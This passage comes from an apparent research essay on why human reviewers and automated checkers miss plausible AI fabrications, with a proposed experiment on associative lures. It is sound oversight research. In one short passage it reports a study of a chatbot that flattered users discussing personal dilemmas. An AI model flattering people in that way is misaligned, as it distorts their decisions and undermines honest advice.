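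Marín's method only had to choose between two answers to the same question, while Sinha's detector had to judge each answer alone against a fixed threshold. This difference matters because the two results seem to contradict each other: Sinha's embeddings failed completely on HaluEval. A deployed checker normally gets one answer at a time, as Sinha's did.

Some of the person's errors look like gaps filled from a schema. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, they described a process that corrects protein folding, which is a different part of molecular biology. Asked what the database command GROUP BY does, they said it splits a query across machines, when it actually gathers rows that share a value. The embeddings did well on errors like the one about CRISPR, which brought in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject. They detected 88% of errors in subjects of that type, but only 57% in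 technical subjects, where a wrong explanation can keep the form and vocabulary of a right one. One person wrote all 212 answers, so the pattern may partly reflect that person's habits.

Marín's simple example of an error that embeddings can't be expected to catch is naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Sydney and Canberra are both Australian cities, and both fit the question. Many people would also guess Sydney, so this error would fool a reader as well as the software.

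TruthfulQA offers a larger test, pairing each of 817 questions with a true answer and a false one that many people believe. Marín scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one, where .5 is guessing. Embedding similarity scored .365 and an entailment model .311, so both rated the misconceptions above the true answers more often than not.

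That is the closest any of these detectors came to the suspected human weakness, but style may be part of the cause. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than false ones. An answer containing "there is no scientific evidence that..." may score badly because of its cautious wording rather than because the misconception is more expected.

### A hundred errors in ten papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested more recent systems on a harder task, finding errors in whole research papers. With help from Claude, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, including errors in statistics, measurement and causal claims. The models found almost all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler and created some by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

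GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 of the 100, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, found 57, including the most errors that no other system found. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems.

The models' misses are only partly correlated, as Litvak concludes, but the correlation is still strong. If the eleven systems in the results had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak reports, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be about 1 in 6,500. Among a hundred errors, there would almost certainly be none that every system missed. In fact there were seven, so some errors are hard for every system.

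All seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission.

An omission differs from a schema-consistent fabrication because the text contains no false detail that could seem familiar or odd. A checker that compares each claim with a source will never detect it. To notice it, a reviewer has to know what a paper of that type should contain. A schema could help with that, or it could lead the reviewer to fill the gap without noticing, as when people remembered books in an office that had none. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but the study didn't test any human reviewers. Litvak also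 cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying what had been deleted from a document, even when they had the original for comparison.

Litvak didn't count false positives, so the score of 71 doesn't measure how reliable GPT-5.5 is as a reviewer. The model made 512 comments on the ten papers. That is about 51 per paper, and about seven of those matched a planted error. The others may have been nonsense, or they may have described real flaws in the original papers. Without its highest reasoning setting, the same model made 704 comments and found 66 planted errors. The better systems generally made more comments, which may explain some of their advantage. Another language model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

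### Comparing people and machines on the same errors

None of these studies gave the same AI errors to human reviewers and automated checkers. Hagendorff and colleagues gave people and models the same trick questions, but answering questions is a different task from reviewing a text. In the audit of answers about heart guidelines, the doctor caught some errors that the software had accepted, but nobody measured what the doctor would have missed without the software.

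Average miss rates don't show whether automated checkers and people miss the same errors. GPT-4o mini missed 33% of the fabrications in Sinha's test, and people missed 71% of the subtle ones in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Even if both had judged the same texts, the model's misses could all have been errors that people also missed, or mostly errors that people caught. Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, where embeddings favored the misconceptions, but their participants read false answers that GPT-3.5 had written, so the embedding and human results can't be matched item by item.

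How much automated checkers' misses overlap with people's probably depends on how the checker works. Similarity detectors should overlap the most on schema-consistent fabrications, since they accept details that are closely related to the source. A language model without the source may not do much better, because it learned what to expect from text that people wrote. Given the source and told to check every claim, it would look up both the overtime and the Olympic fencing. Such a checker should help most with expected details if reviewers miss errors in them because they see no reason to check.

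An automated checker would add less with errors that are hard to see even when someone looks for them. Models have trouble detecting recombined facts, and RAGTruth's annotators missed them too. Every system in Litvak's test failed to detect omissions, and most of the doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients sent replies that overlooked urgent symptoms. People and machines may therefore share more misses on these errors than on the plausible additions that the central hypothesis is about.

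## Should oversight target schema-consistent errors specifically?

Reviewers should concentrate on schema-consistent errors only if that prevents more harm than spending the same time on something else. A high miss rate alone doesn't settle this, because the harm that gets past a reviewer depends on three quantities:

expected undetected harm = number of errors × miss rate × average harm per error

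Suppose a batch of AI summaries contains 20 schema-consistent errors, of which reviewers miss 60%, and 5 schema-inconsistent errors, of which they miss 20%. Reviewers then miss 12 consistent errors and 1 inconsistent one. If all errors are equally harmful, the consistent ones cause about 92% of the harm from missed errors. But if each inconsistent error is ten times as harmful, the consistent ones cause only about 55%, and the case for concentrating on them is much weaker.

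The formula also ignores the true statements that reviewers have to check while looking for errors. Suppose the batch contains 400 claims that readers would expect and 25 that would surprise them. Suppose also that a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first one flagged, checks claims against the sources without error.

| Claims the second reviewer checks | Number of claims | Undetected harm among them | Harm prevented per check |
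|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 425 | 22 | 0.05 |
| Expected claims | 400 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Surprising claims | 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Expected claims that software can't find in the source | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |

Checking expected claims is less efficient than checking claims at random, even though they account for more of the harm, because 380 of the 400 expected claims are true. The last row applies if software can narrow the 400 down to 60 without losing any of the 20 false ones. With time for 60 checks, the reviewer would prevent about 3 units of harm by choosing at random, 12 by working through the software's list, and 17 by checking all the surprising claims first and then part of the list. Expected claims as a whole are therefore too broad a category to target, but those that don't appear to be in the source might be a narrow enough one.

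### The case for targeting

Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to focus it on errors that ordinary reading misses. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a likely example. An AI summary of a simulated patient record mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control", which is a common reason to raise a dose. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated 500 mg of the drug. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening.

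People can find many more errors when they are told which kinds to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged AI answers to questions about their own papers. They first commented freely, then went through a checklist of error types. Eight found invented citation details with the checklist, but only one had noticed any before using it, because their own name was wrong.

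This is the best direct evidence for targeting, but it has obvious weaknesses. The scientists always used the checklist on their second reading, and no comparison group reread the answers without it, so the effect of the checklist can't be separated from the effect of rereading. The checklist turned up no further cases of invented numbers or terminology. The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, which is now an old model. A wrong page number in a reference is also believable, but a reader would not have predicted it.

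Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice and found targeted information more promising than general warnings. In one of them, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains. But none of the 18 compared how closely people scrutinise different categories of content, so the benefit of directing attention to one category rather than another remains an assumption.

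### The case against

The severity of an error may matter more than its plausibility. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a hospital software team in Taiwan whose tool drafts nurses' handover notes. The model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that wasn't in the record, which is a very plausible error. Nurses had to confirm every note, but the team still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. When an error could do serious harm and software can copy the true value, removing the model from that step is better than any kind of review.

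Omissions are another problem, because they contain no lure for a reviewer to watch for. They also seem much more common than fabrications, at least in medicine. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues that found 2 fabrications and 25 omissions in 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those omissions do comparable harm and reviewers miss them as often, a programme aimed only at fabrications would address less than a tenth of the problem.

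Reviewers might also start to distrust ordinary true statements. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of British adults, in which labelling content as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy. Suppose a campaign against plausible errors in the invented batch cuts the miss rate for the 20 expected errors from 60% to 40%, but also makes reviewers flag another 5% of the 380 expected truths. They would catch 4 more errors and raise 19 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when reviewers are checking drug doses, but not meeting notes.

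Finally, if reviewers watch for one category of error and developers fix what they report, the model's remaining errors may increasingly be of other kinds. No study here shows this happening, but *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives some reason to worry. It describes a program that checks an AI agent system every day for each kind of plausible failure that had already occurred there. When the researchers tested the program on four failures they had held back, it detected none. The program helped prevent known failures from recurring unnoticed, but people still had to find new ones.

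### Warnings

A general warning is meant to make readers quicker to suspect an error. It takes almost no effort to give and usually helps a little in laboratory studies, but results from recent trials with AI are mostly discouraging.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, ran a randomised trial of the standard warning with medical students. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Explicit warnings made people consider the chatbot less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

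A warning can even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the information more trustworthy. Banners at the top of the page had no more influence than no disclaimer, perhaps because people are used to seeing them.

The warning that Nahar and colleagues tested in 2024 did help people detect fabrications. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer questions alone and then again after seeing GPT-4o's advice. A disclaimer helped them tell good advice from bad on logic questions from a law school entrance test, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Neither task involved checking facts.

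Long training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about six fictitious cases than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, though, so the course may still have helped.

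### Checking each claim against the source

If reviewers miss errors in expected details because nothing prompts them to look, requiring them to look up every claim should solve the problem, but at a minute per claim, the invented batch would take seven hours. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the time AI saved.

Software can make checking less work by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) tested such a tool for summaries of several documents. People verified claims more accurately and efficiently with its guided layouts than with a plain linear display. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot study in which physicians who relied on linked summaries of patient records often worked faster without becoming less accurate.

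But a link to a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where the physician's first answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right.

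| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more believable to begin with. Even so, a reviewer who opens the source still has to find the particular detail being claimed. A passage on the right disease can look like support for a claim it doesn't make, much as Moses passes for Noah in a question about the ark.

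### Writing down the facts first

A reviewer who writes down the source's key facts before reading the AI's version can compare the two, and is less likely to mistake the AI's details for the source's. This requires reading the source properly, which people often use a summary to avoid.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this on schema-consistent fabrications. They gave 34 employees of a large company questions about its personnel policies, on subjects such as hotel bookings and personal leave, along with the relevant policy document and an AI-drafted answer to correct. Half the drafts were wrong but chosen to seem relevant and plausible. Depending on their group, participants wrote their own answer before seeing the draft, read the document first, or saw coloured highlights on the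 passages most similar to the draft. Each participant had this help on half the tasks.

The three kinds of help improved the answers overall but didn't significantly offset the damage from the fabrications. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. The study had only about eleven people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The physicians in Chanda's study also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

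In a larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied the order directly by having 70 clinicians diagnose cases with AI as either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. However, the trial measured diagnostic performance, not how many fabrications clinicians caught.

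None of these studies had people list the source's facts and compare them with the draft line by line. That would take more work than writing an answer, but it would be more likely to expose an added detail.

### Marking what the source doesn't state

Software could mark details in a draft that are predictable from context but missing from the source. It would first search the source for each detail. If it couldn't find one, it would blank out that detail and ask a language model to guess it from the rest of the text. In the ramp agent's story, the search wouldn't find "overtime" and the model's guesses would probably include it, so the software would mark it.

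The second step may add little. Once software finds that the source doesn't state a detail, it should mark that detail whether or not anyone would have guessed it. Predictability is useful only for deciding which marks to check first when there are too many to check them all. It might even be better to leave predictability out, since a reviewer might miss the fencing too.

No trial seems to have tested this kind of marking, and the nearest one is hard to interpret. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Others considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend this approach.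 But the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changes, not with the group that had no prompt. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they found that the odds of an accurate judgement were about half as high with the assumptions questions as with no prompt.

Marking text where the model is uncertain requires no source, but it is badly suited to catching expected fabrications. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers give the lowest uncertainty to errors the model repeats every time. If a model adds overtime to every version of the summary, the overtime will look safe. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance of the three aids they tried. Readers may also assume that someone has checked whatever the software left unmarked,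 so partial marking could make them less careful with the rest.

### Random audits and planted errors

In a random audit, someone checks a few outputs completely, whatever they look like. This prevents little harm directly. It is mainly useful for estimating how many errors there are, how many of them reviewers missed, and how serious they were, which are the three quantities in the formula. It can also reveal omissions and unexpected kinds of error.

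The rarer the errors are, the more outputs an audit has to check. If 2% of summaries contain a fabrication, an audit of 50 summaries has a 36% chance of finding none. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in random samples of AI-written work, what review each output received and when each defect was found. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate. There appears to be no trial of whether such audits improve review.

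Checks that target these errors might improve review simply by showing reviewers that somebody cares. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers didn't validate AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should test whether their reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to change an outcome, instead of assuming that a human reviewer provides control.

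An organisation can also test reviewers by planting known errors in real work and counting how many they catch. This should also keep reviewers alert, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. However, the organisation pays for the time reviewers spend on fake problems, and before anyone uses the document, it has to remove every planted error they missed.

Researchers have planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, but apparently not to keep reviewers alert over weeks of work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's. A planting programme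 should therefore record what reviewers do about an error as well as whether they notice it. It should also vary how obvious the errors are, because reviewers who see only one kind of planted error will get good at catching that kind.

### When targeting beats uniform checking

Reviewers should check every claim in a short document with serious consequences, such as a discharge note with fifteen claims. Targeting specific kinds of error is more useful when a document is too long for reviewers to check everything carefully.

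When there is too much to check, the best use of the next minute is the claim with the highest value of

chance that it is false × chance that ordinary review misses it × harm if it gets through

assuming that each check takes about as long and is about as reliable. Targeting schema-consistent errors beats uniform checking if this product is higher for the targeted claims than for the average claim. That requires a real gap in miss rates among reviewers who work the way these reviewers do, with the source open if they normally have it open. It also requires a cheap way to separate suspicious expected claims from the many true ones, and a search for details the source doesn't state is the most promising candidate.

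Reviewers should usually start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, because people can often judge the potential harm without knowing whether a claim is true. An unsupported drug dose should be checked before an unsupported remark about the weather, even if both sound natural. Some checks should remain random even when targeting works well, because otherwise nobody would notice if the model started making different mistakes.

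## How would one build an evaluation around associative lures?

The case for targeting schema-consistent errors depends on reviewers missing them more often than unexpected errors. Nobody has measured this difference properly, because no experiment has compared expected and unexpected fabrications that were otherwise alike. Most of what such an experiment needs already exists in research on the Moses illusion and in tests of AI models that answer questions about pictures.

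### Earlier tests that vary the lure

In 2001 the psychologists Hannon and Daneman published 54 trivia questions in three versions. Cai and colleagues later used them to test ChatGPT. In the question about Snoopy, the cat is the "strong impostor" and the mouse the "weak impostor". Only one word changes, so if people object to the mouse more often than to the cat, the difference can't be due to the question's length or the difficulty of its subject.

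An evaluation of AI review can copy most of this design, but the design doesn't test whether a model wrongly objects to details that are unusual but true. Each question has only one true version, and it is the ordinary one. ChatGPT never objected to a sound question, but none of the sound questions contained such a detail.

Early research on the Moses illusion had a similar problem. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, pointed out that studies in which emphasis helped people catch a wrong name had included no undistorted sentences with the same emphasis, such as "It was Noah who took...". They wrote questions in pairs, one distorted and one undistorted, and randomly chose which version each person saw. When they printed the key word in capitals, people overlooked 23% of the distortions, compared with 36% without capitals. But people also objected to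 9% of the undistorted questions, up from 4%. The capitals improved sensitivity a little, but at least as much of the gain came from people being more willing to object.

In another of their experiments, some people only had to say whether each question was distorted. They caught 62% of the distortions, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer the questions. But they also had more false alarms, 11% compared with 5%, and their sensitivity was not reliably different.

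The nearest precedent in AI research is POPE, a test of models that take pictures as input. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether particular objects were in a photograph. Half of the objects were there. The researchers chose some of the absent objects at random, some by how common they were in the whole collection of photographs, and some by how often they appeared with the objects in the picture. The last group are associative lures, such as a keyboard that is absent from a photograph of a laptop.

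InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, correctly said yes to about 93% or 94% of the objects that were present. Its accuracy figures imply that it also said yes to 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the common ones and 45% of the lures. Three of the other models said yes to nearly everything. Testing only absent objects would have shown that these three did badly, but not that they were failing to distinguish present objects from absent ones.

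Those models are long out of date, but later ones showed the same pattern. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 newer models. One, InternVL2.5-26B, wrongly answered yes for 4% of the random objects, 15% of the common ones and 24% of the lures. Many of the models now get over 90% of both present and absent objects right, so the test barely distinguishes good models from each other. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Beyond Logits* (2026), a paper on reducing such errors.

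POPE has the same gap as the trivia questions, because all three of its settings share one set of present objects. *ORIC* (2025) partly fills it by asking about unexpected objects that are present as well as expected objects that are absent. In one office picture, GPT-5 recognised the computer mouse but missed a train. A model that answers based on what suits the scene will fail on both types of question.

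*H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes and takes some of the false attributes from another object in the same picture. An invented example is asking whether the car is red when the car is blue and the bus is red. This is the visual counterpart of "100 passengers and 5 crew", and it shouldn't go in the same category as overtime.

### From documents to lure strengths

For an evaluation with human reviewers, a researcher could start with about 60 documents, each roughly two pages long. Reviewers need a schema for the type of document, so it should be familiar to them, such as news stories for the general public or handover notes for nurses. The events should be obscure or invented, so that reviewers can't check a claim against what they already know.

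Each document needs a gap where a detail could go. In the ramp agent's story, one gap is what he was doing at work that day. The researcher removes anything that fills the gap, shows the rest to 100 people who won't take part in the review, and asks them to complete a sentence such as "He was ... that day". Two coders group answers that mean the same thing, such as "working overtime" and "doing extra hours". An answer's lure strength is the share of people who give it. Psychologists measure backward associative strength the same way, except that their cue is a single word instead of a whole story.

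The guessers should resemble the reviewers, because the reviewers' expectations are what matter. A nurse and a member of the public will fill a gap in a handover note differently.

A hundred people are enough to tell a strong lure from a weak one, but not to make fine distinctions. If 30 of them guess overtime, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. A detail that nobody guesses may be bizarre, or it may be ordinary but not the first thing people think of. So a second group should rate how surprising each candidate detail would be in the story. The unrelated details should be the ones that nobody guesses and most people find surprising.

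A language model can easily provide another measure. The researcher gives it the same story and unfinished sentence, collects 1,000 completions, and groups them by the same rules as the human guesses. Reading off the probability of "overtime" would be simpler, but would miss the probability the model gives to "extra hours". The same model shouldn't also write the errors, because models tend to assign high probability to errors they wrote themselves.

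If how often people guess a detail closely matches how often the model produces it, later evaluations could use the model instead of human guessers. Details that the model often produces but people rarely guess show which measure predicts the errors reviewers miss. People's guesses should remain the main measure because only they measure what the hypothesis is about.

### Writing errors that differ only in strength

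Each gap then gets three false sentences. The guess counts here are invented.

| Version | Sentence in the summary | People who guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong lure | He was working overtime that day. | 30 of 100 |
| Weak lure | He was training newcomers that day. | 3 of 100 |
| Unrelated | He was writing poetry that day. | 0 of 100 |

The sentences have the same length and go in the same place in the summary. Fluency is harder to match. A common measure is the probability a language model assigns to each word, but in this story that measure would rate "poetry" as less fluent only because it is unexpected. Raters should instead judge each sentence's fluency without seeing the story.

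Raters should also judge how severe each version is. The overtime version puts some of the blame for the mistake on the airline, while the poetry version makes the agent look negligent, so people might question the poetry because it is a more serious accusation. If raters find one version much more damaging than another, the researcher should replace it.

All three sentences are additions, but some may take longer to check than others. If an article gives the start and end of a shift, a sentence about overtime may take longer to check than one about poetry, because only the overtime sentence has passages that look relevant to it. The researcher can time a few people as they check each sentence and drop sets in which one version takes much longer. Contradictions, such as a wrong closing day for a restaurant, are easier to check, so they need a separate set with its own matching.

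Language models can help write the errors if they make small changes. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had models plant an error in a summary either by rewriting the whole text or by naming one stretch of words and its replacement. Human annotators then judged whether each edit was contained, false and hard to spot. With Claude 3 Opus, 49% of the replacements passed all three checks, compared with 32% of the rewrites. At the 49% rate, a researcher needs about two attempts for every usable error and needs people to sort the results.

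It also helps to record why each error is an error. The procedure in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) stores the relevant source sentences, the type of error, a justification and the correction. When annotators checked 100 of the resulting items, they agreed that the planted error was valid in 95% of cases.

The other 5% could do real damage if they are mostly strong lures, and they probably are, because an expected detail is more likely to be true. Neuhaus and Hein found this pattern when they rechecked POPE's photographs. In 1.3% of the random cases, 4.4% of the common ones and 7.3% of the lures, they couldn't tell whether the supposedly absent object was there. A few other "absent" objects were present but hard to spot, such as people in the background and a strip of carrot in some coleslaw.

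Suppose reviewers miss 30% of errors, whether the lure is strong or weak. If a tenth of the statements labeled as strong lures are actually true, and reviewers rightly accept them, the apparent miss rate for strong lures will be 37%. The researcher would then report a seven-point gap that came entirely from bad labels. At least two people should therefore check every strong lure against the full source before anyone reviews it.

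### Why true statements must vary too

Reviewers may also flag true statements that are surprising, so the evaluation needs four types of statement: schema-consistent errors, schema-consistent truths, schema-inconsistent errors and schema-inconsistent truths.

The neatest way to create associative lures is to edit the source article and leave the summary unchanged. Half of the reviewers get an article stating that a ramp agent was working overtime, and the other half get one that never mentions it. Both groups see the same summary sentence about the overtime, so its wording can't explain why one group flags it more often. The same method works for a less expected detail, such as the agent writing poems between flights, which one version of the article states and the other omits.

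Suppose reviewers flag the sentences at these rates:

| | Flagged when false | Flagged when true | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-consistent | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Schema-inconsistent | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Reviewers miss 60% of the schema-consistent errors and 20% of the inconsistent ones. Their sensitivity is about 1.4 for both, so the whole gap in misses comes from their criterion, not from being worse at judging expected details. With a criterion of 0.4 for everything, they would have flagged about 61% of both types.

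If reviewers instead flagged only 5% of the inconsistent truths and nothing else changed, the miss rates would still be 60% and 20%. But sensitivity for inconsistent details would rise to about 2.5, and reviewers really would be worse at judging consistent ones. An evaluation without inconsistent truths would give the same result in both cases.

Reviewers could show a high criterion for expected details because they have decided to be lenient, or because all such details, true and false, feel less wrong to them when judged against the same fixed threshold as everything else. The numbers would be identical in both cases. Researchers had the same argument about whether people in the DRM task adopt a laxer standard for related words.

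With a sensitivity of 1.39, reviewers would have to flag about 29% of the consistent truths to catch 80% of the consistent errors. In a batch with 20 expected errors and 380 expected truths, they would catch 16 errors instead of 8, but raise about 111 false alarms instead of 19. Simply urging them to be more suspicious would therefore be a poor tradeoff. They would need something that raises sensitivity, such as looking at the source.

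### Reviewing with and without the source

Reviewers should be split into three groups. The first has the article open in a searchable window next to the summary. The second reads the article, does something else for ten minutes, and reviews the summary from memory. The third never sees the article. To that group, a sentence looks the same whether it is true or false, so any sensitivity they show is due to chance. How often they flag a sentence shows how suspicious it looks by itself, which provides a check on the guesses and surprise ratings.

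Reviewers with the source open in front of them are most likely to fail by never questioning the planted detail. Asking about each sentence in turn would hide that failure, because everyone would have to consider the detail. So half of each group should read the summary as they would at work and mark anything they would query, with a reason. A mark counts as a detection only if the reason names the planted detail. The other half should rate every sentence from 1 (certainly right) to 6 (certainly wrong). If the gap in detection between strong lures and unrelated errors is large in free review but vanishes when people rate every sentence, reviewers miss the lures because they don't stop to question them.

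Software should also record what reviewers who have the source search for and which passages they open. These records would distinguish a reviewer who never looked for overtime from one who looked, found the shift times and took them as support.

A study with realistic error rates needs many more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer gets twelve summaries, six of them with one false detail, two at each strength. To estimate a difference in miss rates to within about five percentage points, the study needs roughly 770 judgements of errors at each strength, or about 385 reviewers for each condition and way of answering. If only one summary in twelve contains an error, each reviewer judges a single error, and the study needs about 2,300 reviewers for each condition and way of answering. Both figures are optimistic because they treat every judgement as independent.

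A sensible compromise is to run the full design with errors in half of the summaries, then repeat only the free review with the source open, using the lower error rate. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the first study will probably overstate how well reviewers do at work. The second shows whether the gap in detection between expected and unexpected errors also changes.

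### The analysis, and what would refute the hypothesis

A mixed-effects model can estimate sensitivity and criterion from all the judgements at once:

z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × Error + b₂ × Fit + b₃ × Error × Fit + reviewer + item

Error is ½ for a false statement and −½ for a true one. Fit is ½ for a schema-consistent statement and −½ for an inconsistent one. With this coding, b₁ is the average d'. A negative b₂ means reviewers have a higher criterion for schema-consistent statements. The difference in d' between the two types of statement is b₃. In the worked example, b₂ is about −1.11 and b₃ is about 0.03. To use all three strengths, the researcher replaces Fit with the share of people who guessed the detail.

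The last two terms are random effects, which account for some reviewers flagging more than others and some items being flagged more than others, whatever their type. Without the item term, the model would count 400 verdicts on the same overtime sentence as 400 separate pieces of evidence about expected errors in general. That could be misleading because a single item can be atypical. The word list for "king", for example, fools hardly anyone despite its strong associations. The model should also let the effects of Error and Fit vary between reviewers.

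The six-point ratings let the researcher test whether the feeling of wrongness varies as much among errors as among truths, as d' requires. If it doesn't, a change in criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. The researcher can also plot hits against false alarms at five thresholds instead of one. If expected and surprising statements fall on the same curve, reviewers distinguish errors from truths equally well in both. The ratings also show whether people who accept a strong lure are sure about it, as they are in the DRM task.

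Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down which results would count against the hypothesis. One reasonable rule is to treat a gap in miss rates of less than ten points between strong lures and unrelated errors as too small to matter. If the miss rate stays flat as lure strength rises, and the whole 95% interval for the gap lies below ten points, the hypothesis is wrong for that way of reviewing. An interval from −5 to 25 points would mean the study was too small to refute the hypothesis.

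If there were a clear gap among people working from memory and none among people with the source open, false-memory research would apply only to the first group. Reviewers might also catch the poetry but miss the newcomers as often as the overtime. They would then be screening out oddities, and once a detail was ordinary enough, it would hardly matter how strongly the context suggested it. The weak lures are included mainly because a test with only two levels of error couldn't reveal this pattern.

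### Are planted errors realistic?

Errors that a model writes on request may be more believable than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs with the kinds of errors beginners make. Two annotators rated 401 programs, about half by real students and half by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which was which. They scored how well each error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's programs averaged 4.27, compared with 3.78 for the students' programs.

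The instructions explain much of this. They required exactly one logical error per program, and the scale gave higher scores to errors with a single recognisable cause. Real students often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach altogether. The annotators classed 28% of the students' programs as having errors that fitted no named type, compared with 7% of Claude's.

The annotators also took 84% of Claude's programs for students' work. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators said the same of programs that students wrote. Annotators who answered "student" nearly every time would mislabel nearly all of Claude's programs, however realistic the programs were.

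Beginners' programs differ greatly from AI summaries, but planted fabrications could easily have the same fault. A single false sentence in an otherwise perfect summary is simpler than a real failure, in which one invention may lead to another, as the overtime led to the exhaustion. Miss rates from a planted test therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for real work. Comparing strong and weak lures is safer, since both are simplified in the same way.

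Newspaper corrections are one source of real errors for such an evaluation. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* by type of error. Many of the errors were believable substitutions, such as Washington State for Oregon State, sales for operating profit, or a price per barrel that should have been per gallon. The researchers imitated the common types by replacing words in other articles, then asked GPT-5.4 to mark the false words without looking anything up. Its F1 score was 52.0% on the imitations and 16.9% on 147 of the real errors.

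Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors require more background knowledge and follow more complex patterns. Selection probably matters too. Every error in a correction had got past the newspaper's own checks, which had removed the easy ones. The imitations had not gone through these checks, and a few dozen of them turned out not to be errors.

The corrections also show that removing errors that seem too easy can leave many real errors out of a test. Thorat and colleagues discarded changed dates, changed numbers and antonyms as trivial, but errors with numbers, dates, units and antonyms make up about 40% of the *Nikkei* corrections.

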